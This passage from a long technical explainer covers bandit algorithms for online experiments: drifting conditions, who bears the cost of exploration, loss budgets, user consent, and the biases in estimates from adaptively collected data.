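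The method requires a platform to keep separate counts for each batch and to send traffic to at least two arms in every batch. When a batch has only a handful of sign-ups, the approximation behind the posterior can put the traffic shares off by several percentage points. A new arm can also take longer to evaluate, because the algorithm can't compare it with the other arms' rates from before it was added.

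### When the ranking depends on the day

Neither DoorDash's comparison nor the basic odds-ratio method can predict that an arm that trails on weekdays will win at the weekend. *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* (Qin and Russo, 2023) presents a form of Thompson sampling for such cases. It keeps a posterior for each arm under each condition, such as each day of the week. The team running the trial also specifies how common each condition will be afterwards, for example one seventh for each day. The algorithm then shows each arm with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best on average over that future mix, whatever today's conditions are.

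This limits how fast the platform can learn. In the standard model, more showings always reduce the uncertainty about an arm. Here, no number of showings on Monday can reveal how people will respond on Sunday, so the algorithm has to keep some traffic on several arms until then.

The trailing arm's share of traffic depends on the prior, which describes how far the ranking might change from day to day. Suppose a platform uses the prior from Qin and Russo's simulation and knows the first five days' results exactly, and one of two arms leads by an average of 0.3 units over those days. The other arm still has about a 15% chance of being better over the whole week, so it gets about 15% of the traffic. A team that expects the ranking to be stable can use a tighter prior and move away from weak arms sooner.

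Qin and Russo simulated a one-week trial with 100 users a day. Standard Thompson sampling, which ignored which day it was, often failed to find a good arm by the end of the week. Their version of Thompson sampling, an equal split and an elimination method all found one, but their version lost less reward than the other two.

A UCB rule with the same information about days also failed. On Monday, most of the uncertainty in an arm's index comes from the rest of the week, so showing the arm repeatedly hardly lowers its index. The rule can therefore show one arm all day and collect no data on how the others perform on Mondays. Thompson sampling avoids this because it picks arms at random.

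Every method worked when the researchers shuffled the days so that each user arrived under the conditions of a random day. The methods have difficulty when the conditions come one after another.

### Forgetting old data

If the ranking changes permanently, old comparisons become misleading and the platform needs to forget them. Discounting, which *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023) traces to a 2006 version of UCB, reduces the weight of old results at every update. For example, a platform could multiply every stored count by 0.9 each day before adding the new results, which would give it a memory of about ten days. A sliding window instead keeps only a fixed amount of recent data. *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings* (2024) contrasts these passive methods with active ones, which look for a change and discard old data only when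 they detect one.

Suppose A has converted 6% of 1,000 visitors a day for 50 days, then drops permanently to 4%, while B's average is 5%. A's average takes another 50 days to fall to 5% if all past data counts equally, but only about a week if the weight of past data is multiplied by 0.9 each day.

Rules designed for fixed rates are slow to detect such changes because they keep regret low by rarely showing versions that seem worse. By the Lai–Robbins formula, a rule choosing between buttons with rates of 5% and 6% shows the worse one to only about one visitor in 900 after the first million. If that button suddenly became the better one, the platform would have little new data showing the change. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that any rule with logarithmic regret under fixed rates can have regret of order at least T / ln T over T visitors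 when rates change abruptly.

Discounting older data doesn't solve the weekend problem, because B still received most of the slow weekend's traffic. If the platform multiplies the weekday counts by 0.9 before adding the weekend's, A's average is 9.5% and B's is 6.5%. Even halving the weekday counts leaves A ahead, 9.1% to 6.3%.

Kim's simulations compare both repairs under different kinds of change. The table gives the average number of events, such as clicks or sign-ups, lost over four million visitors. Discounting removes 10% of the old evidence at each update:

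| What changes between batches | Usual Thompson sampling | Usual, with discounting | Odds-ratio method | Odds-ratio, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,157 | 2,161 | 1,152 | 2,226 |
| The level shared by all arms | 6,317 | 6,462 | 1,246 | 2,476 |
| The differences between arms | 20,276 | 9,911 | 18,218 | 7,990 |
| Both | 35,386 | 28,895 | 21,342 | 8,183 |

When drift is shared by all arms, the platform should compare arms within each period and keep the old comparisons. When the ranking of the arms changes lastingly, it has to discount old comparisons. If both occur, it needs to compare arms within each period and discount the older comparisons. When the ranking follows a weekly pattern, last weekend's data are still useful next weekend. Qin and Russo's method keeps these data, which discounting would gradually throw away.

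Discounting older data roughly doubled the losses when nothing changed. A platform with a ten-day memory never becomes more certain than ten days of data allow, so it never stops exploring. *Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms* (2025) reports a simulation with fixed rates in which the regret of a discounted UCB rule grew in proportion to traffic. Kim also let the algorithm choose its own discount rate, but in three of five simulated settings it did worse than the best fixed discount rate by more than the margin set in advance.

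A team can tell which kind of drift it has by splitting traffic equally for a while and measuring the daily gap between arms. With 1,000 showings of each button a day and click rates of 5% and 6%, chance alone gives the daily gap a standard deviation of about one percentage point. If the observed standard deviation is 1.5 points, the real variation is about √(1.5² − 1²) = 1.1 points, so the arms' relative appeal is changing from day to day. Kim found this pattern among 80 products in a Japanese fashion shop's recommendations, where differences between products moved more than the overall click rate. The estimate is rough because each product got only about three clicks a day.

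Keeping track of a changing gap means continuing to show arms that look worse. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that this loss is unavoidable even if the same arm is best throughout. When rates drift at a limited speed, the extra regret for knowing every current difference to within an interval of width w is of order:

(K / w²) × (1 + L / w)

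K is the number of arms, and L is the limit on how far a rate can move over the whole trial. Halving the interval w takes about four times as much traffic when rates are stable, and about eight times as much when L is much larger than w.

### Uneven batches and the first few days

A platform that updates once a day applies the same split to everyone who arrives the next day, however many people that is. Suppose 1,000 visitors see the two buttons in equal numbers on the first day. Button A is worse, but by luck it leads with 30 sign-ups to 25. Thompson sampling gives A about 75% of the next day's traffic. That day a promotion brings in 10,000 people who are twice as likely as usual to sign up, so about 7,500 of them see A.

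On the third day, traffic and sign-up rates return to normal. B is ahead, by 10.8% to 9.8%, and gets about 95% of the visitors. But B's average falls quickly as it takes in ordinary visitors, while A keeps most of its high average from the promotion. By the end of the fourth day A leads again, and it gets around 60% of the traffic for the next few days, so a lead of five sign-ups on the first day has affected the whole week.

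Fiez and colleagues warn that uneven daily traffic at Amazon could give a single update too much influence on the rest of a trial, and that in short trials the first few days could largely determine the later split. Comparing the buttons within each day would fix the averages here, since B does better from the second day on.

Cumulative gain also gives the right ranking, but it weights each day by its traffic, so the promotion day counts as much as ten ordinary days. This is fine if the team wants to know which button would have earned the most during the trial. If the promotion won't happen again, the team should give that day less weight, as Qin and Russo's method allows.

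A team can limit the influence of early results by keeping the split equal for the first full week. It can also make later changes more gradual. Kim describes raising each arm's probability of being best to a power below 1, then rescaling the values to add up to 100%. With a power of one half, a 90/10 split becomes 75/25. The team could start with a power of zero, which gives an equal split, and increase the power as data arrive, although Kim did not test such a schedule.

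Some commercial tools correct the reported results but not the traffic split. As Kim describes it, Optimizely's software divides a trial into periods with a constant split, measures the difference between arms within each period, and combines the differences. This protects the reported results from Simpson's paradox, but the bandit still sets the traffic split using each arm's own record.

A bandit that updates only a few times may not beat an equal split, even if it allows for changing conditions. *AExGym* (2024), a set of benchmarks for adaptive experiments, includes tests on ASOS data. In these tests, standard Thompson sampling had much higher regret than an equal split. Versions that took account of time did slightly worse than the equal split when they could update only in large batches, but substantially better when they could update more often. In a replay of a field experiment with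 ten arms, standard Thompson sampling did 1.8% worse than an equal split, while a version that allowed for changing conditions and gave the runner-up more traffic did 0.5% better.

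## Who pays for exploration and how the cost is limited

Even a bandit that adapts well to changing behaviour has to show some people a version that turns out to be worse. Regret measures the total expected reward lost this way, but not which people bore the loss or how serious it was for each of them.

Regret measured in lost purchases doesn't capture every harm to users. A dull headline and a faulty payment form may lose the same number of purchases, but the faulty form can also charge someone twice. Regret also doesn't measure the confusion caused by a page that keeps changing. If a bandit splits traffic equally between two layouts and picks one at random on each visit, a person who visits five times has a 94% chance of seeing both. At a 90/10 split, the chance is still 41%. When the arms are other people's work, such as videos or shop listings, a creator can lose income because of a few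 unlucky early results.

### Equal versions, unequal traffic

Luck has the most influence on how many users see each arm when the arms are equally good. In *Bandit Allocational Instability*, Chen and Lu (2026) simulated Thompson sampling on two identical arms that each succeed half the time. They ran 20,000 trials of 5,000 users each. The number of users who saw the first arm varied over almost the whole range from 0 to 5,000. If a coin toss had picked the arm for each user, the number would nearly always have been between 2,400 and 2,600.

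Regret was zero in every trial, but if the arms had been two equally good video creators, one of them could have ended up with almost no audience. Chen and Lu suggest that such imbalances could make creators feel unfairly treated, put in less effort or leave, though they do not measure these effects.

The swings are a side effect of learning quickly. To keep regret low, a rule has to react strongly to small differences between arms, and when the arms are equal those differences are pure chance. Chen and Lu prove that for any rule whose worst-case regret per user tends to zero, and for a large number of users T:

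worst-case regret × worst-case variability ≥ a constant × T^(3/2)

Variability here is the standard deviation, over repeated trials, of the number of users who see an arm. A rule with the best possible worst-case regret, which is of order √T for T users, must have variability of order T, the largest possible. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a UCB rule with a bigger bonus could cut variability from 10,000 to 1,000 with 10,000 users, but its worst-case regret would rise from 100 to 1,000. Chen and Lu conclude that the platform should stop learning and split traffic equally if the harm to creators grows faster than the square of the variability.

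### Rare trials with very large losses

A bandit rule can also have low average regret and still do disastrously in a few trials. Fan and Glynn studied rules that match the Lai–Robbins lower bound, including KL-UCB and Thompson sampling, in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (2021). They found that with normally distributed rewards, the chance that regret exceeds a large value x shrinks only about as fast as 1/x, so regret ten times as large is only about ten times as rare.

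These losses nearly always start when the best arm gets a few poor early results and the rule then shows it too rarely. The rule is far less likely to overrate a worse arm for long, because it keeps showing that arm, which would have to keep getting lucky results.

Yes-or-no outcomes are somewhat safer. With the two sign-up buttons, A at 5% and B at 6%, suppose that nobody who sees B at first signs up. KL-UCB's index for B then falls below 5% after about ln t / 0.0513 showings, or 193 when t is 20,000. Each visitor who sees B has a 94% chance of not signing up, so the chance of 193 failures in a row is 0.94^193, which is about one in 150,000, or 20,000^(−1.21). Other unlucky starts make the true chance higher, but Fan and Glynn prove that the exponent is right in the long run. A loss ten times as large is then about 16 times as rare.

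More exploration makes large losses rarer. If KL-UCB uses 2 ln t in place of ln t, the exponent doubles, and a loss ten times as large is about 260 times as rare. Long-run regret also roughly doubles, from 147 to 294 lost sign-ups per million visitors by the Lai–Robbins formula. The extra exploration gives some protection when the model's assumptions are wrong. Fan and Glynn show that average regret can grow much faster than the logarithm of traffic if rewards vary more than the rule assumes, or if one visitor's result is correlated with the next.

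### When one group explores for another

One group of users can also end up doing most of the exploration. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an app that gives driving directions over two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, one in twenty can use either bridge and the rest can reach only the bottom one.

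A UCB rule sends drivers who have a choice over the bridge it has less data on. When the rule serves everyone, it has far more data on the top bridge, so it sends these drivers over the bottom one. When it serves only the minority, it sends them over the top one. Sharing the app with the majority therefore makes the minority worse off if the top bridge is faster and better off if the bottom one is. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do about as well as the better of these two arrangements in every case.

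The example shows that more data can hurt a group, but the harm is small. Raghavan and colleagues set the difference between the bridges at 1/√T, which is 0.001 for a million drivers. Only about 2,500 of them have a choice, so even if they all took the wrong bridge, they would lose about 2.5 units of reward in total. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, add that the harm occurs only early on. If the difference stays fixed while traffic grows, the majority's data can only help the minority in the long run.

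Baek and Farias are more concerned with a lasting imbalance. Suppose a platform tests a new layout that converts 4% of both phone and desktop users. The current phone layout converts 5%, and the current desktop layout converts 8%. By the Lai–Robbins formula for a million visitors, ruling out the new layout with phone users alone would take about 12,300 showings and lose 123 sign-ups. With desktop users alone, it would take about 1,050 showings and lose 42 sign-ups.

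If the groups share data, 12,300 showings are enough for both. Each showing loses 0.01 sign-ups on a phone and 0.04 on a desktop, so the plan that loses the fewest sign-ups gives all the showings to phone users. Phone users then lose as much as they would have alone, and desktop users lose nothing. Baek and Farias prove that, under broad conditions, rules with the lowest total regret divide the loss this way.

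They propose dividing the losses from exploration by the Nash bargaining solution, a standard idea from economics. It measures how much each group saves compared with learning alone, then picks the plan with the largest product of those savings. A plan that leaves any group with no saving has a product of zero. In the layout example, desktop users would take about 530 of the showings and lose 21 sign-ups. Phone users would lose 117 instead of 123, so the plan would lose more sign-ups overall than it saves.

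Sharing the burden can be much cheaper when the groups have more in common. Baek and Farias applied the method to records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between people. They calculated the long-run regret of three racial groups, which they label A, B and C:

| Plan | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
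| Lowest total regret | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
| Nash solution | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |

Under the plan with the lowest total regret, group C gained little from the shared data. The Nash solution more than tripled group C's reduction in regret, from 7.6 to 24.6, while raising total regret by only 1%. All of the losses from the change fell on group B. A platform can use such a method only if it knows which group each user belongs to.

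### Screening, gradual rollout and stable versions

The cheapest way to protect users is to keep bad versions out of the trial. Pinterest, where people save and share images, cannot afford to try every new item on its users. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, describe how it selects the most promising ones with this estimate:

estimated rate = (predicted rate × N + engagements) / (N + showings)

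The prediction comes from a model that uses the content itself and data from outside Pinterest, and N is the number of showings the prediction counts as. If the model predicts 3%, N is 100 and an item gets two engagements from 200 showings, the estimate is (3 + 2)/300, or 1.7%. The system stops exploring an item when even its upper confidence bound is too low, or when it has enough engagement to compete without help.

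Strict screening can also exclude the best version. Meta's predictive model ranked the best of its fifty email texts 19th, so a shortlist of ten would have left it out. Screening is safer for removing faults, such as a button that doesn't work on some phones, than for guessing what people will like.

Some faults appear only in live use, so it helps to release a new version to a small share of users first. If a fault affects 1% of the people who see the version, showing it to about 300 people gives a 95% chance that the fault occurs at least once. A fault that affects one person in a thousand requires about 3,000 people. A site with 10,000 visitors a day could reach 300 people by showing the version to 1% of visitors for three days before raising the share, provided it records errors as well as sign-ups. Because the share changes between stages, the team should compare versions within each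 stage to avoid Simpson's paradox.

A platform can keep users from switching between versions by converting each user's ID into a fixed number between 0 and 1 and showing button B to everyone whose number is below B's current share. When the share rises from 10% to 30%, 20% of users switch once from A to B, and the rest keep the version they had. If the share goes up and down, users whose numbers are close to it will still switch back and forth.

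Fixing each person's version at the first visit avoids this, but the bandit can then assign versions only to new users. Anyone who starts with a poor version keeps it until the platform drops that version. The team also has to count people instead of visits, since ten visits by one person are not ten independent results.

### What a traffic cap costs

Many companies test new versions on only a small part of their traffic. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives 10% as an example. If the reward can't be negative, capping the new version at 5% of traffic guarantees that the platform keeps at least 95% of the current version's expected sign-ups, however bad the new version is.

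The cap also slows the test. These figures use the standard sample-size formula, with A as the current button and B as a new one that is either one percentage point better or one point worse:

| Share of visitors who see B | Visitors needed | Sign-ups lost if B is better | Sign-ups lost if B is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16,300 | 82 | 82 |
| 20% | 25,500 | 204 | 51 |
| 5% | 85,800 | 815 | 43 |

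Cutting B's share from 50% to 5% saves 39 sign-ups if B is worse but loses another 733 if B is better. A tight cap therefore makes the most sense when a bad version could do serious harm or when most new versions fail.

### Conservative bandits: a budget for losses

A fixed cap stays in place even after a new version has shown that it is nearly as good as the old one. Wu and colleagues propose a limit on losses instead. If α is the share of the current version's reward that the platform is willing to risk, then at every point in the trial:

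expected sign-ups so far ≥ (1 − α) × current version's rate × users so far

Suppose the current version converts 5% of users and the trial will have 10,000 users. The current version alone would produce 500 sign-ups, so with α at 5% the platform may risk 25 of them. If it assumes that an untested arm produces no sign-ups, each showing of that arm risks 0.05 sign-ups, so the platform can show it 500 times.

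The platform can't use all 500 at the start, because the limit applies throughout the trial. Each showing of the current version adds 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 sign-ups to the budget. Each showing of a worthless arm uses 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, which is 19 times as much. The platform can therefore show the untested arm to one user in twenty, the same as under a 5% cap.

The difference comes when results arrive. The Conservative UCB algorithm from Wu and colleagues follows these steps for each user:

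1. Find the arm with the highest upper confidence bound.
2. Calculate what the budget would be after showing it, valuing every showing of a new arm, past or present, at that arm's lower confidence bound.
3. Show the arm if the budget would not fall below zero, and otherwise show the current version.

Suppose 30 of the 500 people who saw the new arm signed up. A 95% interval for its sign-up rate runs from about 4.2% to 8.4%. If the algorithm assumes the low end, 4.2%, each showing uses only 0.0055 sign-ups from the budget. By the same estimate, the 500 past showings used less than the algorithm had allowed for, so about 21 sign-ups remain in the budget. That is enough for another 3,800 showings in a row.

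In practice, the interval has to be wider because the algorithm checks it after every user. The simplest interval in the paper allows for much noisier rewards than sign-ups. With that interval and a 5% error rate, an arm averaging 6% would count as worthless for its first 18,000 showings, which would take about 360,000 users if one in twenty is shown that arm. A team with low conversion rates should use an interval designed for yes-or-no data.

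A simpler plan would show only the current version until the budget covers everything the bandit might lose. In the example, building a budget for 500 showings that earn nothing takes 9,500 users, so the platform would learn nothing about the new arm until the end of the trial. Wu and colleagues prove that Conservative UCB has a much smaller penalty, which is added to the ordinary regret rather than multiplying it. Halving α roughly doubles this penalty. They tested the algorithm only in simulation, with a current arm at 0.5, one better arm at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. With an allowance of 10%, its average regret eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB.

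The limit applies to expected sign-ups, and actual totals vary by chance. Even a platform that showed everyone the current version would get fewer than 475 sign-ups from 10,000 users about one time in eight. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) sets a stricter condition, that the reward actually received must stay above the limit. This is possible because the paper assumes the default arm gives a known, constant reward, which isn't true of sign-up buttons.

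A company may also be willing to accept some loss at the start. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) adds a fixed reserve to the budget and does not require a known rate for the current version. A reserve of five sign-ups would allow about 105 showings of an untested arm straight away. Data from before the trial can improve the estimates but doesn't add to the budget.

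Loss budgets work less well when a version has lasting effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that returning to the current policy may not rebuild the budget if exploration has left the system in a bad state. For example, if a new notification makes people opt out, the platform can't reach them by going back to the old one. The budget is also a total over all users, so a platform can stay within it while one group bears the whole loss.

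### When variety among users does the exploring

Deliberate exploration is sometimes unnecessary. A contextual bandit that always picks the arm that looks best for each user can still collect data on every arm, because different arms look best for different people. If a short page seems to suit phone users and a long one desktop users, both pages keep getting visitors without anyone seeing a version the platform expects to be worse for them.

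Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that this greedy approach can be enough for two arms when users' characteristics vary sufficiently. According to Raghavan and colleagues' summary of the conditions, each arm must be the best choice for a constant fraction of users. They also prove that a greedy rule does nearly as well as any other algorithm in a different model, where small random variations affect the information about every option. In that model, the harm that a majority can cause a minority also almost disappears.

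A team usually can't tell in advance whether its users vary enough, so Bastani and colleagues propose Greedy-First, which starts with the greedy rule and switches to deliberate exploration only if the data show that it is needed. In their simulations, Greedy-First explored less and performed better than Thompson sampling and UCB.

None of this helps when the platform ignores users' characteristics and looks for a single best button for everyone. The greedy rule then gets stuck on the worse of the two sign-up buttons in five cases out of eleven.

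### What users gain from exploration

Limiting exploration protects the people in a trial but harms those who come later. A site with 1,000 visitors a day loses 3,650 sign-ups a year if it keeps button A because nobody tests B. The standard test loses 82 sign-ups, about as many as keeping A loses in eight days. Even that figure overstates the harm to users, because regret compares each person's outcome with the best arm. Without the test, everyone in it would have seen A, so half of them got a better button than they otherwise would have.

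The benefit of exploration is harder to measure on platforms that recommend other people's work. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, studied a short-video platform that serves billions of people. An ordinary A/B test can make exploration look useless because, when users in the test group discover good new videos, the system also recommends those videos to the control group. Only the test group sees the weaker recommendations made during the search.

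Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users might see only one 5% of the videos, while another 5% of users see a different 5%. In one group, the system reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received enough positive responses, it lost this help and had to compete on its own. The table shows how many more videos in that group went on to reach each level:

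| Positive responses after the help ended | Period | Increase in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | 119% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 59% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 48% |
| 1 million | 3 months | 51% |
| 10 million | 3 months | 54% |

The extra videos included both major hits and modest successes. The gap between the groups widened over time because creators in the exploring group made more videos that found an audience.

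To test whether viewers benefit from a larger choice, Su and colleagues removed a random part of the library for some users for four weeks, keeping each user's reduced library the same throughout. The number of satisfied daily users, with satisfaction predicted from surveys, fell significantly, and the fall grew over time. In another test, lasting six weeks on 0.3% of traffic, a form of Thompson sampling raised positive responses to new videos by 1% to 3%, and the number of satisfied daily users also increased.

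The six-week test is the most direct evidence that exploration helps viewers. The argument from library size is weaker because it combines two separate results. Removing random videos also takes away established favourites, which may hurt more than failing to discover new ones. Su and colleagues warn that the benefit of a larger library may level off.

Gudmundsson and colleagues at Pinterest found it impractical to split every collection of content between groups of users. They say the split is expensive, and that people who see only a small part of the content have a worse experience than they would after a full launch. Pinterest instead shows one group only content created before the experiment began. For everyone else, it adds new content and removes an equal amount at random, so both groups have the same amount to choose from.

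The new content first reduced engagement and later increased it by more, because people kept coming back. Between 2024 and 2025, its contribution to successful sessions grew by 24% in North America and 49% elsewhere, and the number of successful content providers rose by 99%. This comparison measures the value of fresh material as well as of exploring it, and other changes between the two years may have contributed to the rise in providers.

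Gudmundsson and colleagues also found that Pinterest could reduce the need for exploration by correcting its ranking models. The models had learned to rely on an item's past engagement, which a new item doesn't have. During training, the engineers randomly hid this information so that the models would rely more on the content itself. The models could then make better predictions about new items, which reduced the need for a bonus that shows people items whose appeal is uncertain.

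### Consent and objections to experiments

People in these trials rarely know that they are taking part. The best-known dispute about this followed a 2014 paper by Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock on emotions at Facebook. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent.

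Defenders of the Facebook experiment argued that the site's ranking already chose which posts people saw, so the experiment only varied something that happened every day. Critics saw it as a psychological experiment on people who had not agreed to it. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (Puschmann and Bozdag, 2014) describes how the two sides used different analogies to support their positions.

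In the study, Facebook reduced positive posts to see whether people's mood would suffer, and did not expect those people to benefit. By contrast, a team testing two sign-up buttons would normally be willing to give either one to everybody.

Many people object even to tests of that kind. In 2019, Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering subjects from healthcare to poverty reduction. In one, a hospital wanted doctors to follow safety precautions and could print them on badges or on posters. Participants tended to accept giving everyone badges or giving everyone posters, but found it less acceptable to assign them at random to learn which worked better. Meyer and colleagues saw this as a harmful mistake, because introducing either policy untested also exposes people to something that may not work.

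Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn replied that the averages could be misleading. If half of the participants rate badges 5 and posters 2, and the other half do the reverse, each policy averages 3.5. If everyone rates an experiment comparing the two as low as the policy they like less, the experiment averages 2, even though nobody objects to experimenting itself.

Patrick Heck, Meyer and others answered in 2020 by asking the same people to rate both policies and the experiment. A substantial share rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less, which the averages can't explain. Both sides can be partly right. A platform's team can remove a version that users object to, but if users object to random assignment, better versions won't satisfy them, and the team has to explain why it is testing or let people decline.

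Letting people decline can also bias the results, because those who agree may respond differently from those who don't. In 2017, Raquel Benbunan-Fich, a researcher in information systems, distinguished ordinary tests of a page's appearance from experiments that change the underlying code to deceive users. For deceptive experiments, she proposed a code of conduct, an independent board to hear users' complaints, and explicit consent through a tool like a website's cookie notice.

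Bandits add a further difficulty because an algorithm decides how many people see each version. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues considered the ethical questions urgent because automated experiments were reaching services that many people depend on, such as transport and healthcare. According to Microsoft's page for the related research project, *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016), there had been very little public debate about them.

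A reviewer can approve a fixed test knowing how many people will see each version, but a bandit may send 5% or 95% of users to any given version. The reviewer therefore has to judge whether each version would be acceptable if nearly everyone saw it, or limit its share before the trial starts.

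## Stopping the experiment and estimating the effect

When a bandit trial ends, the team has a leading version and a log of how people responded to every version. The team can't analyse this log like a fixed test's, because early results influenced which versions later users saw. Each version's average tends to be too low, though the winner's may be too high, and the estimated difference between versions is often imprecise.

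### Why averages come out too low

Suppose two arms each succeed half the time. The first visitor sees arm 1, the second sees arm 2, and the third sees whichever did better, with arm 1 winning ties. If arm 1 succeeds with the first visitor, it gets the third, and its expected average is 75%. If both arms fail, arm 1 gets the third visitor and its expected average is 25%. If arm 1 fails and arm 2 succeeds, arm 2 gets the third visitor and arm 1's average stays at zero. Over all these cases, arm 1's expected average is 43.75%, although its true rate is 50%.

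The example comes from *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017), which proves that the arms' averages are too low in expectation under any rule that favours arms with good results and meets one further technical condition. Epsilon-greedy, UCB rules and Thompson sampling normally qualify. This happens because an arm that starts well is shown more often, which pulls its average back towards the truth, while an arm that starts badly is shown too rarely for its average to recover.

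The bias also appears in larger trials. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial that splits traffic equally for the first half, then sends 90% of it to the leader. If there are 20,000 visitors and both sign-up buttons truly convert 5% of them, the halfway leader gets another 9,000 visitors and finishes with an average measured rate of about 5.06%, while the other button gets another 1,000 and finishes at about 4.86%. Each button leads half the time, so its expected measured rate is about 4.96%, below the true 5%.

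That error is small, but the bias can be large in short trials. In simulations by Nie and colleagues with five arms and 40 rounds, averages were too low by about 0.27 to 0.37 standard deviations of a single result. The bias almost disappeared in long trials with epsilon-greedy, but with the greedy rule it was still about 0.2 standard deviations after 1,000 rounds.

### Why the winner can look too good

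A team usually reports the average of the winning arm, and often stops the trial because that arm is doing well. Both choices push the reported figure up. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separate these effects from the downward bias caused by the allocation rule. For an arm named in advance, they show that:

bias = −(covariance of the arm's average and its number of showings) / (its expected number of showings)

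Under a bandit with a fixed end date, a high average is associated with many showings, so the bias is negative. Stopping when results look good reverses this relationship. If a team alternates between buttons and stops at A's first sign-up, a high average for A means it had few showings. If A's true rate is 5%, its expected average at that point is 15.8%.

Picking the version with the highest average adds an upward bias to its estimate, even in a fixed test. If ten identical buttons each have a true conversion rate of 6% and 2,000 visitors see each one, the highest observed rate will be about 6.8% on average.

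These biases can partly cancel, and the net direction is often hard to predict. One exception is the algorithm lil'UCB, which stops once one arm has been shown far more often than all the others combined. Shin and colleagues show that the average of the arm it picks is always too high in expectation. A team that has read only about the downward bias might wrongly treat that average as a cautious estimate.

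### Too little data on the loser

Even without bias, a bandit's estimate of the difference between two arms can be poor because it has so little data on one of them. Suppose 500 of 20,000 visitors see button A, which converts 5%, and the rest see B, which converts 6%. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 500 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 19,500) = 0.0099, or 0.99 percentage points

With an equal split it is 0.32 points, about a third as large. The table shows what the team gains for each extra sign-up it gives up. The last column is the chance that an ordinary test at the 5% level detects B's advantage, assuming the number of showings was fixed in advance.

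| Showings of A | Sign-ups lost | Standard error (points) | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.99 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.52 | 49% |
| 4,000 | 40 | 0.39 | 72% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.32 | 87% |

Showing B more often hardly improves the estimate of the effect. Even if the team knew B's rate exactly, it would need about 4,600 showings of A to match the precision of the equal split. A longer bandit trial eventually reaches that precision, but slowly. At the Lai–Robbins rate, going from one million visitors to a hundred million cuts the standard error only from 0.18 points to 0.16.

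### Trials in education

Education researchers have measured these problems because teachers want students to get the better material but also want to know whether it is better. *Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments* (Rafferty, Ying and Williams, 2019) simulated trials with just enough students for an equal split to have 80% power. Thompson sampling cut power to 57% for yes-or-no outcomes and 49% for normally distributed ones. Doubling the number of students raised these figures to 79% and 69%. When the versions were identical, the false-positive rate rose from 5.0% to 9.4%, and it could rise further if weaker students tended to take part first.

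Thompson sampling still had an advantage for students. A bandit trial long enough to have good power gave the worse version to fewer students than a short fixed test whose winner then went to everyone else, because a short test sometimes leads to the wrong choice. The bandit trial identified the worse version as better in only 0.13% of simulations.

Williams, Nogas and colleagues ran Thompson sampling in three university courses (*Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm*, 2021). In one, students who had tried a problem saw the answer alone, a hint or a worked solution, and rated how helpful it was. The algorithm gave 60 students the worked solution, six the hint and two the answer alone. The worked solution had an average rating of 0.79 and the answer alone 0.25, but with only two students in the answer-alone group, the difference was not statistically significant.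 The researchers had counted each rating ten times so that the algorithm would favour one version sooner, which made the split more uneven.

They then simulated trials with 785 students and tried several ways to analyse the data. The power figures are for success rates of 45% and 55%:

| Allocation and test | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split, ordinary test | 5.0% | 81.2% |
| Thompson sampling, ordinary test | 13.4% | 56.2% |
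| Epsilon-greedy, ordinary test | 6.3% | 39.2% |
| Thompson sampling, inverse-probability weights | 11.0% | 35.9% |
| Thompson sampling, test calibrated to the algorithm | 4.5% | 17.4% |

For the calibrated test, Williams and colleagues ran Thompson sampling many times on identical arms and recorded how large the apparent differences became. Counting only larger differences as significant brought false positives back under control. But identical arms often produced large differences, so the test then missed most real ones.

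### Reweighted estimates

Inverse-probability weighting removes the bias, but a few results can dominate the estimate. In the trial that sends 90% of later traffic to the leader, each later result from the trailing arm counts five times as much as an early one. An arm's estimate is therefore precise when the arm does well early and noisy when it does badly. The estimate's distribution is a mixture of these two cases, so the usual confidence interval, which assumes a normal distribution, is unreliable.

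Hadad and colleagues make the variance more predictable. For each visitor t, they calculate a score for the arm, where e is the probability that the visitor would see it and the guess is based on earlier results, such as the arm's average so far:

score = guess + (reward − guess) / e if the visitor saw the arm, and the guess alone otherwise

The simplest version of their estimate is a weighted average of these scores:

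estimate = (sum of √e × score) / (sum of √e)

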